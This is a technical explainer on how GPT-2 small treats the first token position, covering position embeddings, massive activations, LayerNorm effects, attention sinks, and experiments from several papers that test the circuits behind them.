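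Adding the token vectors makes the peak less sharp. Position 7 and the special token at the start then get most of the attention between them, while positions 6 and 8 get about 7% each. If the model uses LayerNorm as GPT-2 does, LayerNorm accounts for part of the change.

A circle with a period of 512 would need an enormous multiplier to produce such a narrow peak, so this model's position embeddings probably also contain components that change quickly from one position to the next. The sparse autoencoder results support this. In this head, nearly every feature responds to a single position, and the features for over 120 of the first 128 positions align with the corresponding position embeddings.

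Another head in the same layer attends mainly to the token two places back. With position embeddings alone, it gives that token about 59% of its attention, the previous token 28% and the token three places back 10%. The rising score and penalty in GPT-2's head 2.2 could not produce this pattern in ordinary text, because they exclude the current token but not the one before it.

With position embeddings alone, the simpler previous-token head cannot attend from position 1 to position 0. The model also fails to copy pairs of tokens that start at position 0. After a pair has occurred once, the model gives the second token an average probability of 5.5% when the first appears again, but only about 0.0007% if the original pair started at position 0. This attention failure could be the cause, but the problem could also lie in what the head copies from position 0 or in the induction head that uses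 it.

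## What is unusual about the first position

Position 0 in GPT-2 small has a longer position embedding than any other position. In the middle layers, its residual stream also has a far larger norm than the stream at any other position, mainly because of one coordinate. The early MLP blocks connect these two features. The embedding's length can't carry over directly, because LayerNorm removes a vector's length before any block processes it.

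### The longest row in the position table

Kamoda and colleagues plotted the variance of the 768 numbers in each row of the position table. The variance is nearly constant over most of the context, exceptionally high in row 0 and very low in row 1023. For a row whose numbers average zero, the squared norm is 768 times the variance, so a row with four times the variance has twice the norm. Neither they nor Gibson, who plotted the norms, printed values for individual rows.

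The first and last rows of the table are probably unusual for different reasons. Row 1023 may have received no training signal, as Kamoda and colleagues also suspect. They show that in head 0.0 the position–position scores from queries at positions 1019 to 1022 nearly coincide, while those from position 1023 stay flat around zero. A very short vector gives small scores with everything, so this result is not separate evidence for undertraining. Row 0 must have grown during training. Kamoda and colleagues propose that its high variance helps make position 0 an attention sink.

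The length of row 0 matters in layer 0 because it determines how much of the normalised vector comes from position. Token vectors and position embeddings are nearly at right angles, so their variances roughly add. If a token vector and an ordinary position embedding had equal variance, each would supply half the variance in the first attention block's input. If row 0 had nine times that variance, position would supply 90% at position 0 and the token 10%. The vector there would then point mostly along p_0 whatever the first token was, and later blocks could respond to that direction.

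### A coordinate of 3,000

The second anomaly appears when GPT-2 runs on text. On book passages, Ning and colleagues found a large spike at position 0 in the average norm over layers 2 to 8. At the other positions, norms rise gradually from layer to layer and jump in the last layer, but never get as large as at position 0.

They also gave the model every token in its vocabulary as a one-token prompt. Position 0 can attend only to itself, so its residual stream depends only on the first token, and these prompts produce all 50,257 values it can have at any given layer. Their average norm is very high in the middle layers but not in the first or last ones.

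The spike appears in GPT-2 even without a special token at the start of the text. Ning and colleagues added one to Llama's passages but not to GPT-2's. Measurements on GPT-2 small, which may not be the model they used, also show the spike. On one short prompt that starts with endoftext, coordinate 447 reaches about 3,000 at position 0, while the values at later positions are typically about a hundred times smaller.

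A value this far beyond the rest is called a massive activation. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. In each model, one or two early blocks add the extreme values, and a few late blocks add nearly the same values with the opposite sign. The blocks in between typically contribute a hundred to a thousand times less to those coordinates, so the extreme values stay in the residual stream until the late blocks cancel them. The norms that Ning and colleagues measured in GPT-2 rise and fall in the same way.

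### The effective positional encoding

Ran-Milo and colleagues traced GPT-2 small's massive activations back to the position table. They define the effective positional encoding, or EPE, of position i as

EPE_i = p_i + MLP(p_i)

where MLP is the MLP block of layer 0, which they call the first layer. The EPE is a position embedding plus what that block outputs when given the embedding alone, without a token, attention or normalisation.

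At position 0, coordinates 138, 378 and 447 of the EPE are extreme outliers, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. If that standard deviation covers all 768 coordinates, these three account for at least about 88% of the variance. The squared deviations of 768 numbers, measured in standard deviations, always add up to 768, and three deviations of 15 contribute 3 × 225 = 675. Because the total is fixed, none of the three could exceed about 18 standard deviations, so they would be similar in size.

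The MLP block probably produces at least one of these outliers, the one at coordinate 138, because the position table hardly varies along that coordinate. In the token table, coordinate 138 tends to be higher for common tokens. One of the 1,024 positions could still have an unusual value there, since a single outlier raises the standard deviation by only about a thirty-second of its size.

To test whether the EPE describes what position contributes when a token is present, Ran-Milo and colleagues ran the block on the token vector with and without the position embedding:

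N_i = [e_i + p_i + MLP(e_i + p_i)] − [e_i + MLP(e_i)]

If the MLP block were linear, the token's contribution would cancel and N_i would equal EPE_i. The real block is non-linear and has biases, so the two can differ. For example, a constant output bias cancels in N_i but adds the same term to EPE_i at every position.

The median cosine similarity between the two vectors is above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at position 0. A high cosine is easier to reach at position 0 because a few coordinates dominate the comparison. If three coordinates held 88% of each vector's squared length and matched perfectly, the cosine would be about 0.88 even if the other 765 were unrelated.

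A harder test compares the EPE at position 0 with the positional contribution of all of layer 0, including attention and LayerNorm. The median cosine falls to 0.76, with 80% of cases between 0.67 and 0.80. At 0.76, the direction of the EPE accounts for 58% of the squared length of the actual contribution, so the EPE is a fair but inexact approximation of what leaves layer 0. According to an earlier version of the paper, this comparison makes sense only at position 0, because attention at any other position mixes in information from preceding tokens.

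### Which layer produces the spike

The rise to 3,000 comes mainly from a different MLP block, the one in layer 2. This seems to conflict with an account that starts in layer 0, even allowing for different ways of numbering layers. The measurement that attributes the rise to layer 2 uses head numbers that start at 0 and layer numbers that go up to 11, the last of GPT-2 small's 12 layers when counting from 0, so its layer 2 is almost certainly layer 2 here. If its layer numbers started at 1, the block would be in layer 1, still after layer 0.

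| Stage | Layer, counted from 0 | Layer, counted from 1 | State at position 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| position embedding | before layer 0 | before layer 1 | the longest row in the table |
| MLP block | 0 | 1 | coordinates 138, 378 and 447 stand out in the EPE |
| MLP block | 2 | 3 | coordinate 447 rises to about 3,000 |
| later layers | from 3 | from 4 | the norm stays very large, then falls near the end |

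The two findings fit together as successive steps. Layer 0 produces a distinctive pattern at position 0, and the MLP block in layer 2 responds to it with a very large output. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that exchanging the EPE directions of positions 0 and 1 in layer 0's MLP output removes most of the later attention to position 0, which is evidence that the first step matters for later ones. Their figure of 15 standard deviations doesn't measure the absolute size of the spike after layer 0, because it compares the three coordinates only with the rest of the same vector.

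Their paper states that later MLP blocks process the positional encoding in a similar way to the first, "though more weakly". This is harder to reconcile with this sequence, because layer 2's contribution is large in absolute terms. The remark would make sense if it describes how later blocks respond to the original position embedding, rather than to the state they receive when the model runs.

The MLP block in layer 2 uses the same weights at every position, so only its input can make position 0 different. LayerNorm fixes the overall size of that input, apart from the learned scale and shift, so a larger input cannot by itself explain the large output. At position 0, a small number of the block's 3,072 hidden neurons become strongly active. Their contributions to coordinate 447 add up instead of cancelling, and the output bias increases the total. The same weights also raise coordinate 447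 at other positions, but much less.

Producing an output of 3,000 requires large hidden activations. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' norms, and in GPT-2 models trained further or from scratch, the largest set of output weights for any coordinate has a norm of around 10. With weights of that size and no bias, the hidden activations would need a norm of at least 300.

Llama reaches a similar result by other means. Sun and colleagues found that the spike in Llama 2 7B comes from the MLP block of layer 1, counted from 0, and disappears in layer 30 of 32. Llama's MLP blocks multiply two sets of hidden values together, so the output in a spike coordinate is approximately

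λ(s · h)²

where h is the normalised input, s is a direction that nearly all spike coordinates share, and λ sets the size of each. Doubling the input's component along s quadruples the output. Because the coordinates share one direction, they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. GPT-2's MLP blocks contain no such multiplication, and for large inputs their non-linear function is nearly a straight line, so this formula does not carry over. GPT-2 also has a learned vector that identifies position 0, whereas Llama, which has no position table, has to detect the first position in some other way.

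### What remains after LayerNorm

LayerNorm prevents the spike from overwhelming every later calculation, but only by making the rest of the vector tiny. Suppose that one coordinate is 3,000 and the other 767 are close to zero. The mean is 3,000/768, or 3.9, and the standard deviation is

√(3,000²/768 − 3.9²) ≈ 108

After LayerNorm has subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation, the spike is

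(3,000 − 3.9)/108 ≈ 27.7

This is close to the largest value any coordinate can have at this stage. With 768 coordinates, the limit is √767, or about 27.7, however large the original number is.

Division by 108 also shrinks the other coordinates, so a difference of 1 between two possible first tokens becomes less than 0.01. At a position where the standard deviation is 3, the same difference would become 0.33, about 36 times as much. The loss relative to other positions therefore depends on their standard deviation, and would be a hundredfold only if that were about 1.

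The next table shows how the effect grows with the spike, assuming the other coordinates have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3.

| Spike before LayerNorm | Spike after | Standard deviation of the other coordinates after |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.4 | 0.94 |
| 300 | 26.7 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 27.6 | 0.083 |
| 3,000 | 27.7 | 0.028 |

Once the spike exceeds a few hundred, making it larger hardly changes its value after normalisation and mainly shrinks what is left of the token's information. With a spike of 3,000, the normalised vectors for two unrelated first tokens would have a cosine similarity of about 0.999.

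LayerNorm's learned scale g cannot restore the lost token information. It could reduce coordinate 447, but g is the same at every position, so enlarging the other coordinates at position 0 would also enlarge them at every other position.

A key is a linear function of this vector plus a bias, so the key at position 0 is nearly the same for every first token. Leaving aside g and β, it is approximately

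k_0 ≈ 27.7 · W_K[447] + b_K

where W_K[447] is the row of the key matrix that multiplies coordinate 447. The other two spike coordinates would add similar terms without making the key depend more on the token. An exception would be a head whose key weights for the spike coordinates are close to zero, because the small remainder could then matter.

The key is constant but not especially long. LayerNorm gives the vectors at all positions the same length before applying g and β, so the spike changes how that length is distributed over the coordinates. In GPT-2 small's middle layers, the keys at position 0 are much shorter than later ones. In head 7.0, the key at position 0 is so short that the bias b_K makes up an unusually large part of it. Softmax cancels the bias's effect on attention, but someone comparing raw keys could mistake the bias for a property of the first position.

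### Distorted plots and similarities

The spike can dominate analyses of the residual stream itself, where it appears at full size. PCA, for example, works with squared coordinates, so a value of 3,000 has enormous weight.

If the coordinates at ordinary positions have a standard deviation of 3, each ordinary vector has a squared length of 768 × 9 = 6,912. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the squared lengths of the 1,023 ordinary vectors add up to about 7.1 million. The spike alone contributes 9 million, or 56% of the total. In a text of 40 tokens, its share would be 97%. The first principal component would then mostly show how position 0 differs from the other positions, and subtracting the average beforehand would make little difference.

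Averaging over many texts makes this worse, because the content of ordinary positions varies from text to text and partly cancels, while the spike is nearly the same in every text.

Ning and colleagues deal with this by leaving position 0 out of most of their plots. In others, they keep it but scale every vector to length 1 before applying PCA, which reduces position 0's share to one part in 1,024. The two treatments gave nearly identical plots of GPT-2's positional patterns, so the helix they found in the middle layers is not a product of the spike. They also note that UMAP, another method for plotting high-dimensional data, is sensitive to such outliers when it uses straight-line distance but not when it uses cosine distance.

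Cosine similarity is not always safe either, because it removes the length of a vector but not the dominance of one coordinate within it. Suppose someone represents each 40-token text by the average of its residual vectors. The spike contributes 3,000/40 = 75 to coordinate 447 of every average. If the other positions contain unrelated vectors with a standard deviation of 3, their part of the average has a norm of only about 13. Two texts with nothing in common would then have a cosine similarity of

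75² / (75² + 13²) ≈ 0.97

Dropping position 0 before averaging would bring the cosine similarity close to zero in this example. In real text it would stay higher, because GPT-2 small's residual vectors at different positions often have a cosine similarity above 0.5 even without the spike.

The same arithmetic applies to sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, since their training usually minimises squared error. A 10% error in reconstructing the spike adds 300², or 90,000, to the loss, as much as failing completely on 13 ordinary vectors. If every training text includes position 0, training therefore strongly favours using some of the autoencoder's features to reconstruct it. Leaving that position out of the training data or rescaling the vectors first avoids this.

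### How large the spike needs to be

The table of normalised values suggests that GPT-2 would work much the same with a smaller spike, and an informal experiment supports this. When a developer continued training the published GPT-2 small, the spike fell from about 3,000 to about 1,000. According to the table, that drop would lower the normalised spike only from 27.7 to 27.6, although it would triple the remaining token information.

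Why it fell is unclear. The developer suggested that the optimiser may be responsible, because the new run started without the original optimiser's running averages of past gradients. The new runs also used OpenWebText, started every training window with a new document and prevented tokens from attending across document boundaries. These were probably changes from the original training, and any of them could affect position 0.

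LayerNorm explains why the spike's size is so loosely fixed. Raising the spike from 3,000 to 3,100 would increase its normalised value by less than 0.001, so the change would have almost no direct effect on the prediction error. Small influences, such as the optimiser's behaviour or weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, could therefore shift the size over a long training run. LayerNorm does not explain why the original training made the spike as large as 3,000.

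The developer also trained models from scratch. In the ordinary GPT-2 design, large activations and large weights developed over roughly the first 10 billion tokens. A modified version replaced the residual stream at position 0 with a separate learned vector after every MLP block. Its values at that position stayed between −3 and 3, and the model still learned to predict text and to attend heavily to position 0. After LayerNorm, such a vector can have the same effect as a massive activation, because a few of its coordinates still stand out from the rest. It is uncertain whether the change reduces accuracy, since the unmodified runs became unstable at around 8 billion tokens, possibly because of a programming error.

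Better-controlled experiments also show that the spike and the strong attention to position 0 can each occur without the other. Sun and colleagues suppressed the massive activations in Llama-style models by changing how normalisation works. The attention sinks remained, and language modelling did not get worse. In GPT-2-style models with a modified softmax that lets a head's attention weights add up to less than 1, the first token no longer dominated attention, but the residual stream still developed extreme values.

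## Why later tokens attend to the first position

Ran-Milo and colleagues found that in layers 3 to 10 of GPT-2 small, later tokens give position 0 an average of 56.3% of their attention on inputs of 40 tokens, where an even spread would give about 3.4%. They attribute much of this to the query bias b_Q, which increases attention to position 0 because of the unusual state that the early MLP blocks create there.

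### A preference that every query shares

Before the division by 8, the query bias shifts the score of key j, for every query, by

Δ_j = b_Q · (x̂_j W_K)

If Δ_0 is much larger than the other shifts, every later token favours position 0.

Ran-Milo and colleagues computed Δ_j at every position in every head of layers 3 to 10, leaving out layers 0 to 2 and the last layer, where sinks are weaker. Adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax output, so to make heads comparable they subtracted the lowest shift in each head and input from all the shifts there. The shifts at position 0 are much larger than those at other positions and clearly separated from them.

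To test whether position causes this, they multiplied each position's effective positional encoding (EPE) by the heads' key matrices. In most heads, only the resulting key for position 0 aligns with the query bias. The alignment also shows up in individual coordinates. The product b_Q · W_K[d] is how much Δ_j changes when coordinate d of the normalised vector rises by 1. Its absolute value is unusually large at coordinates 138, 378 and 447, the three where the EPE of position 0 has its massive activations.

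How large does the advantage have to be? Suppose position 0 has a score A higher than each of n other keys, whose scores are all equal. Its share of the attention is then

f = exp(A) / (exp(A) + n), so A = ln(n · f/(1 − f))

For a share of 56.3%, A is 3.6 with 29 other keys, about the average in this experiment, and 7.2 with 999. Before the division by 8, these advantages are about 29 and 57. The spike in coordinate 447 reaches 27.7 after normalisation, so it could produce the smaller advantage alone if b_Q · W_K[447] were only slightly above 1 (with LayerNorm's scale folded into W_K).

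With 1,000 tokens, an advantage of 3.6 would give position 0 less than 4% of the attention. A head that keeps a strong sink in long texts must therefore favour position 0 by more than that. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* that the share of heads with a sink tends to fall as the input gets longer.

### Ten conditions

To test the circuit, Ran-Milo and colleagues altered GPT-2 small while it processed 300 inputs. They took 100 each from SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks), and cut every input to exactly 40 tokens. They measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of the input give to position 0, over all heads of layers 3 to 10. Leaving out the first half matters because early tokens have few other positions to attend to.

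The last column below gives the advantage A over 29 equal keys that would produce each result. These values are only rough, because the measurements average over heads with very different attention patterns.

| Condition | Attention to position 0 | Share of baseline | Equivalent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.563 | 100% | 3.6 |
| Query bias set to zero in every layer | 0.251 | 44.7% | 2.3 |
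| First position embedding replaced by the second | 0.017 | 3.0% | −0.7 |
| EPE directions of positions 0 and 1 swapped ("Swap EPE") | 0.035 | 6.2% | 0.1 |
| Raw embedding directions of positions 0 and 1 swapped ("Swap PE") | 0.557 | 99.0% | 3.6 |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% | 3.6 |
| All MLP blocks skipped | 0.283 | 50.3% | 2.4 |
| All position embeddings removed | 0.099 | 17.5% | 1.2 |
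| Key weights for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 set to zero | 0.367 | 65.2% | 2.8 |
| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 0.563 | 100% | 3.6 |

The sink in GPT-2 small depends on the first position's embedding, p_0, and hardly at all on which token comes first. Deleting the first token's vector changes almost nothing, but replacing p_0 with p_1 removes the sink. Position 0 then gets only half the attention it would under an even split, probably because many heads attend more to recent tokens and nothing offsets its distance any more.

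Some components of the circuit are not strictly necessary, although Ran-Milo and colleagues say they all are. Without the query bias, position 0 still gets about seven times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. The experiment also removes the bias from layers 0 to 2, where it has other effects, such as making layer 0's heads favour recent tokens. Losing those effects could account for some of the drop to 0.251.

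Similarly, skipping the MLP blocks prevents coordinate 447 from rising to about 3,000 but also removes everything else those blocks compute. Even so, half of the sink remains. "Swap EPE" is a much smaller change but has a larger effect, probably because position 1 receives the direction that normally marks position 0 and so competes for attention. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that the sink moves with that direction, although the figure of 0.035 is evidence only that it leaves position 0. They got similar results when they swapped position 0 with positions other than 1.

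### What "Swap PE" changes

The "Swap PE" experiment does not give the model the first two position embeddings in the wrong order, although its name suggests that it does. If it did, the result of 0.557 would mean that p_0 has no special role, which would contradict the 0.017 from replacing p_0.

Both swaps act on the output of layer 0's MLP block. Let m_0 and m_1 be that output at positions 0 and 1, and let û_0 and û_1 be the two directions to exchange, scaled to length 1. In "Swap EPE" these are the directions of the effective positional encodings, and in "Swap PE" those of the raw embeddings p_0 and p_1. The procedure measures how much of û_0 the first output contains, α = m_0 · û_0, and then makes the changes

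m_0 ← m_0 − αû_0 + αû_1

m_1 ← m_1 + αû_0 − αû_1

By this point the MLP block has already responded to p_0 at position 0. "Swap PE" removes only the part of that response that lies along p_0. If that part is small, so is α, and the experiment changes very little. The response that matters is concentrated in a few coordinates, and the position table hardly varies along at least one of them, coordinate 138, so the swap probably leaves most of that response in place.

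The original p_0 also remains in the residual stream, so "Swap PE" can't show whether later layers use p_0 directly. "Swap EPE" leaves p_0 in the stream at position 0 too, but attention there falls to an even share, so the raw embedding is not enough to maintain the sink once the MLP's response has moved. Together, the experiments suggest that p_0 causes the sink through the MLP block.

### Queries that point the same way

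Another experiment on GPT-2 small left the position embeddings unchanged and altered only coordinate 447 at position 0, just after LayerNorm. On one short prompt, a small increase raised attention to position 0 for 99.9% of the combinations of head and later position in layers 4 to 11. A decrease had the opposite effect.

Raising the normalised coordinate by δ changes just one score for each query:

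s_i0 ← s_i0 + δ(q_i · W_K[447])/8

Attention to position 0 rises if q_i · W_K[447] is positive and falls if it is negative. The 99.9% figure therefore means that almost every query in every head of these layers lies on the same side of its head's key direction for coordinate 447. Plots of the queries from a second, longer prompt show the same pattern. The later keys mostly lie on the other side.

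This arrangement lets a short key receive most of the attention. Suppose a query has length 8, so that dividing its dot product with a key by 8 leaves a score equal to the key's length times the cosine of the angle between them. A key of length 2 at a cosine of 0.8 scores 1.6, while a key of length 8 at a cosine of −0.3 scores −2.4. With this difference of 4, the short key receives about 65% of the attention even when there are 29 of the longer keys. Gu and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3 8B, where the first key is short but receives the most attention because of its angle.

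The query bias is an obvious reason for the queries to be similar, since it is the same at every position, but it may not be the only one. Residual vectors at different positions in GPT-2 small often have a cosine similarity above 0.5. If several vectors of equal length have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.5, a shared component can account for half of each one's squared length. W_Q turns that shared component into a constant part of every query, which acts like a second bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that models without a query bias could use a constant feature in this way. GPT-2 may do so too, which would help explain the 0.251 that remains when b_Q is zero.

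The sink that remains after three coordinates are removed from the key weights has another possible explanation. When a spike dominates the normalised vector at position 0, the other coordinates are small, so the key there becomes close to a constant that softmax cancels, and its score is effectively near zero. If the other keys' scores are mostly negative, position 0 still has the highest score. Ran-Milo and colleagues do not identify the sources of the remaining sink, and no published experiment separates the two explanations.

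### Little to read at position 0

The effect of heavy attention to position 0 depends on the size of the value vector there. In GPT-2 small's middle layers, that vector is much shorter than the value vectors at later positions. Gu and colleagues found the same in Llama 3 8B.

Even a longer value vector at position 0 would carry little information about the text because, like the key there, it would be nearly the same whatever the first token was.

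The attention weight on position 0 can still be informative, because it controls how much the head copies from other positions. If position 0 gets 95% of the attention, the other tokens share 5%, and their contribution is a twentieth of what it would be if position 0 got none. If the weight on position 0 drops to 20%, their contribution becomes 16 times as large. A head can therefore adjust the strength of its output from token to token, even though softmax forces its weights to add up to 1.

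### A resting place for idle heads

The most common explanation of the sink builds on this. A head that has nothing relevant to attend to must still put its attention somewhere, and attending to a token with a very small value disrupts the output least. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, note that Vig and Belinkov described the pattern in 2019 as "null attention", before the term "attention sink" existed.

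They give an example from the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special token at the start. In the example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the starting token has the smallest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

If attention sinks form because softmax forces the weights to sum to 1, models without softmax should not need them. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which calculates each weight separately and lets the total vary, and no sinks formed. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the related theoretical claim that softmax models need sinks for trigger-conditional tasks, in which a model must respond only when a certain trigger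 is present.

Gated attention provides a more specific test because it multiplies a head's output by a learned factor, which can switch the head off without a sink. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models with several kinds of gate. Gates that depended on the current internal state greatly reduced the sink with little effect on prediction error, but a strong sink remained when the gates depended only on the token or its position. This is the expected result if the sink serves to switch heads off according to context.

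Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, found that models do not need a sink when they have a gate. At one learning rate, gating reduced the share of heads with a sink from 54% to 0.5% in a model with about 1 billion parameters, and the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 52.3% to 54.6%. A different modification raised the share of sink heads above 70% and reached the same score. With five times as much training data, gating no longer had a clear advantage over the ordinary model. The amount of attention to position 0 does not seem to determine a model's performance, as long as the model has some way to silence a head.

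The resting-place account of GPT-2 is still inferred from other models. The small values at position 0 fit it well, but Ran-Milo and colleagues explain how the sink arises without making any claim about its purpose.

### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose that attending to the first position benefits the whole network by limiting how much information mixes between tokens. Each attention block replaces part of a token's information with an average over other tokens. Repeated averaging makes the vectors at different positions more alike, and in a deep enough model they could become hard to tell apart. Attending to the first position slows this down because its value vector is close to zero and adds little to the average.

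Their argument uses a bound on how strongly a change to token i can affect token j in the last layer. Information can travel from i to j along many paths, each of which stays at the same position in some layers and moves to another in others. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each path and adds up the products. Suppose a sink takes 56% of the attention in every head and the other weights shrink in proportion. Each move between ordinary tokens then keeps 44% of its former weight, and a path with three moves keeps 0.44³, or about 9%. The path that stays at one position loses much less, because the residual stream carries a token's own vector forward regardless of attention.

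The bound is only an upper limit on the effect, and it treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would also change them. To measure the effect, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", and tracked the change through the layers. The change spread much more when they removed the special starting token, and the attention patterns became smoother. This agrees with the theory, but Gemma normally receives that token, so removing it could disturb the model in other ways.

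The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. Barbero and colleagues report support for both predictions, and found that about 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks. But the evidence on size is mixed. Gu and colleagues compared five model families, including GPT-2, and found that larger models tended to have stronger sinks in only one family, Pythia. They found sinks even in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters.

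The sink may limit mixing between tokens, and it may let heads stay inactive when they are not needed. These explanations are compatible, because if many heads write almost nothing at a given token, less information moves between tokens, whether or not training favoured the sink for that reason. The experiments on Gemma do not separate the two explanations, because they do not measure which benefit lowers the prediction error.

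### The spike as a by-product of training

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen and Yao, 2026) gives an account based on optimisation, which concerns the massive activation more than the sink. In this account, the sink produces the massive activation during training, even though the activation may help to produce the sink in the finished model.

Training adjusts a model's weights using gradients, which measure how the prediction error would change if each number in the model changed. They pass backwards through the same connections that carry information forwards. If g_i is the gradient at a head's output for position i, the gradient at the value vector of position 0 is

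a_00 g_0 + a_10 g_1 + a_20 g_2 + …

If 1,000 later tokens each give position 0 a weight of 0.56, those weights add up to about 560, while an average later position receives a total of only about 0.44. Chen and Yao measured this concentration in Llama-style models with roughly 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters. The gradients for keys and values peaked sharply at the first token, and the peak was larger for values.

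A massive activation shrinks the gradient that reaches the residual stream through normalisation. Normalisation divides a vector by its standard deviation in the forward pass and divides the gradient by the same number in the backward pass. In GPT-2 small, a standard deviation of 108 at position 0 instead of 3 would make the gradient 36 times smaller. This could explain why training makes the activation far larger than its effect on attention requires.

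Chen and Yao tested the idea by changing each value vector v to

v · |v|² / (|v|² + C)

where C is a positive number that the model learns for each head. Long vectors hardly change, while short ones, such as those of the sink, shrink further and pass back much less gradient. Models trained this way kept their sinks but had smaller spikes. The result supports the gradient account without fully isolating it, because the formula also gives the model a new way to make the sink's value small. A model that no longer needs the spike for that purpose might let it shrink for this reason instead.

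The modified GPT-2 with a separate learned vector at position 0 also kept a strong sink without a spike. If the sink were only a side effect of the spike, it should have disappeared. The experiment is a weaker test of the gradient account, because replacing the stream at position 0 also stops gradients there from flowing back into the shared MLP weights.

Optimisation also affects the sink. In small Llama-style models, Gu and colleagues found that sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps and were weaker at low learning rates. Raising the weight decay from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of sink heads from 15% to 41%. At a weight decay of 5 the sinks vanished, but the model also predicted text much less well. This dependence on training settings does not show that the sink is useless, since the same settings also affect how well a model learns everything else.

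### Sinks without a position table

Most newer models have no learned position embeddings, and many have no query bias, but they still form sinks at position 0. Gu and colleagues compared GPT-2 XL with three models that use rotary embeddings. The table gives the percentage of heads in which the first token gets more than 0.3 of the attention on average.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
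|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

All four models still have sinks when the input is random tokens, so the sink does not depend on meaningful text. The models differ when every token is the same. Rotary embeddings don't change the values, so each head averages identical values and gets the same result whatever its attention weights are. Every position therefore has the same state and develops the same massive activation, and attention spreads over all of them. In GPT-2 XL, the position embeddings keep the positions distinct, and p_0 still marks the first one.

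When tokens differ, rotary models can recognise position 0 from the causal mask alone. Peng and colleagues studied how this happens in Llama 3.1 8B. Position 0 attends only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector, while later positions average several. Averaging vectors that partly disagree makes the result shorter. If all values have length 1 and a cosine of c with one another, the expected squared length of their average is

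c + (1 − c)(a_i0² + a_i1² + … + a_ii²)

At position 0 the squared length is 1. With c = 0.5 and even attention over 17 tokens, it is about 0.53, a length of 0.73. In layer 0 of Llama 3.1 8B, the average length falls from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.63 at position 16, a ratio of 0.72. The early MLP blocks turn this difference into a large activation with a nearly fixed direction.

Llama's special starting token speeds this up but is not essential. Without it, the sink is weaker in the first two layers and practically unchanged from layer 2 onwards. In Mistral 7B v0.3, however, removing the token reduces the share of sink heads from 87% to 2%. Peng and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's training with a sliding window, in which later tokens can soon no longer attend to position 0. In Qwen3 4B, which has no special starting token, the sink forms later than in Llama and becomes prominent after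 layer 7, where the norm at position 0 rises sharply.

GPT-2 small has the same causal mask, so its first position would differ from the rest even without position embeddings. This might partly explain why the first position still receives 0.099 of the attention, about three times an even share, when Ran-Milo and colleagues remove all position embeddings. Training put little pressure on GPT-2 to develop this signal, because p_0 already identified the first position before layer 0.

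Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also form in transformers without MLP blocks and in models without position encoding. Therefore, no part of GPT-2's circuit is necessary for sinks in every transformer. They conclude that methods for removing sinks may have to differ between architectures. For example, changing the query bias would weaken the sink in GPT-2 but is impossible in a model that has no query bias.

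## Telling positional attention from content-based attention

An attention plot shows how much weight each token gets, but not whether that weight depends on the token's position or its content. Telling the two apart requires changing the input or comparing the weights with those that position alone would produce.

### A bright first column

In GPT-2's middle layers, later tokens usually attend much more to the first token than to any other. If the text begins with "Paris", the attention heads could be responding to the word itself, to the position embedding p_0, or to the fact that the first token can attend only to itself. Three edits distinguish these explanations.

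| Edit | If heads respond to the word | If they respond to p_0 | If they respond to being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| replace the first word | attention changes | no change | no change |
| put another token in front | attention moves to position 1 | attention stays at position 0 | attention stays at position 0 |
| give the first token p_1 instead of p_0 | no change | attention drops | no change |

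In GPT-2 small, the interventions by Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that p_0 is the main cause. Their results are averages over all the heads in eight layers, so a particular head could still respond to the opening word. A claim about one head requires repeating the edits for that head.

Adding a token in front is the least clean of the three edits, because it also moves every original token one place to the right and gives each of them one more token to attend to. Swapping p_0 with the embedding of a later position is also imperfect. The token that receives p_0 still attends to the tokens before it, so its state in later layers is not quite that of a real first token.

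### Heads at rest

Induction heads, such as 5.1 and 5.5, depend on an earlier copy of the current token. Without one, they attend mostly to position 0, so on a text with few repetitions they look like any other head with an attention sink.

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, avoided this problem by excluding attention to the first token. When GPT-2 small processed sentences from Wikipedia, that token received 57% of all attention on average, and over 97% in some heads. With it excluded, head 5.1 had the longest average attention distance of any head, 14.2 tokens, yet its entropy, a measure of how widely attention is spread, was among the lowest. A head that attends to a few distant tokens must have some way of selecting them, and this one concentrated on words in repeated phrases.

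To compare the remaining weights, one can rescale them so that they add up to 1 again:

a′_ij = a_ij / (1 − a_i0)

Removing position 0's weight and rescaling the others to sum to 1 gives exactly the pattern the head would have produced with position 0 masked and all other scores unchanged, because softmax divides every exponentiated score by the same sum. For example, if position 0 has a weight of 0.90 and another token has 0.08, that token has 80% of the remaining weight.

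Rescaling also magnifies very small weights. If position 0 has 0.999 of the attention, the rescaled pattern describes the remaining 0.001, which hardly affects the head's output. When Vig and Belinkov calculated entropy, they therefore skipped any token that gave more than 90% of its attention to the first token.

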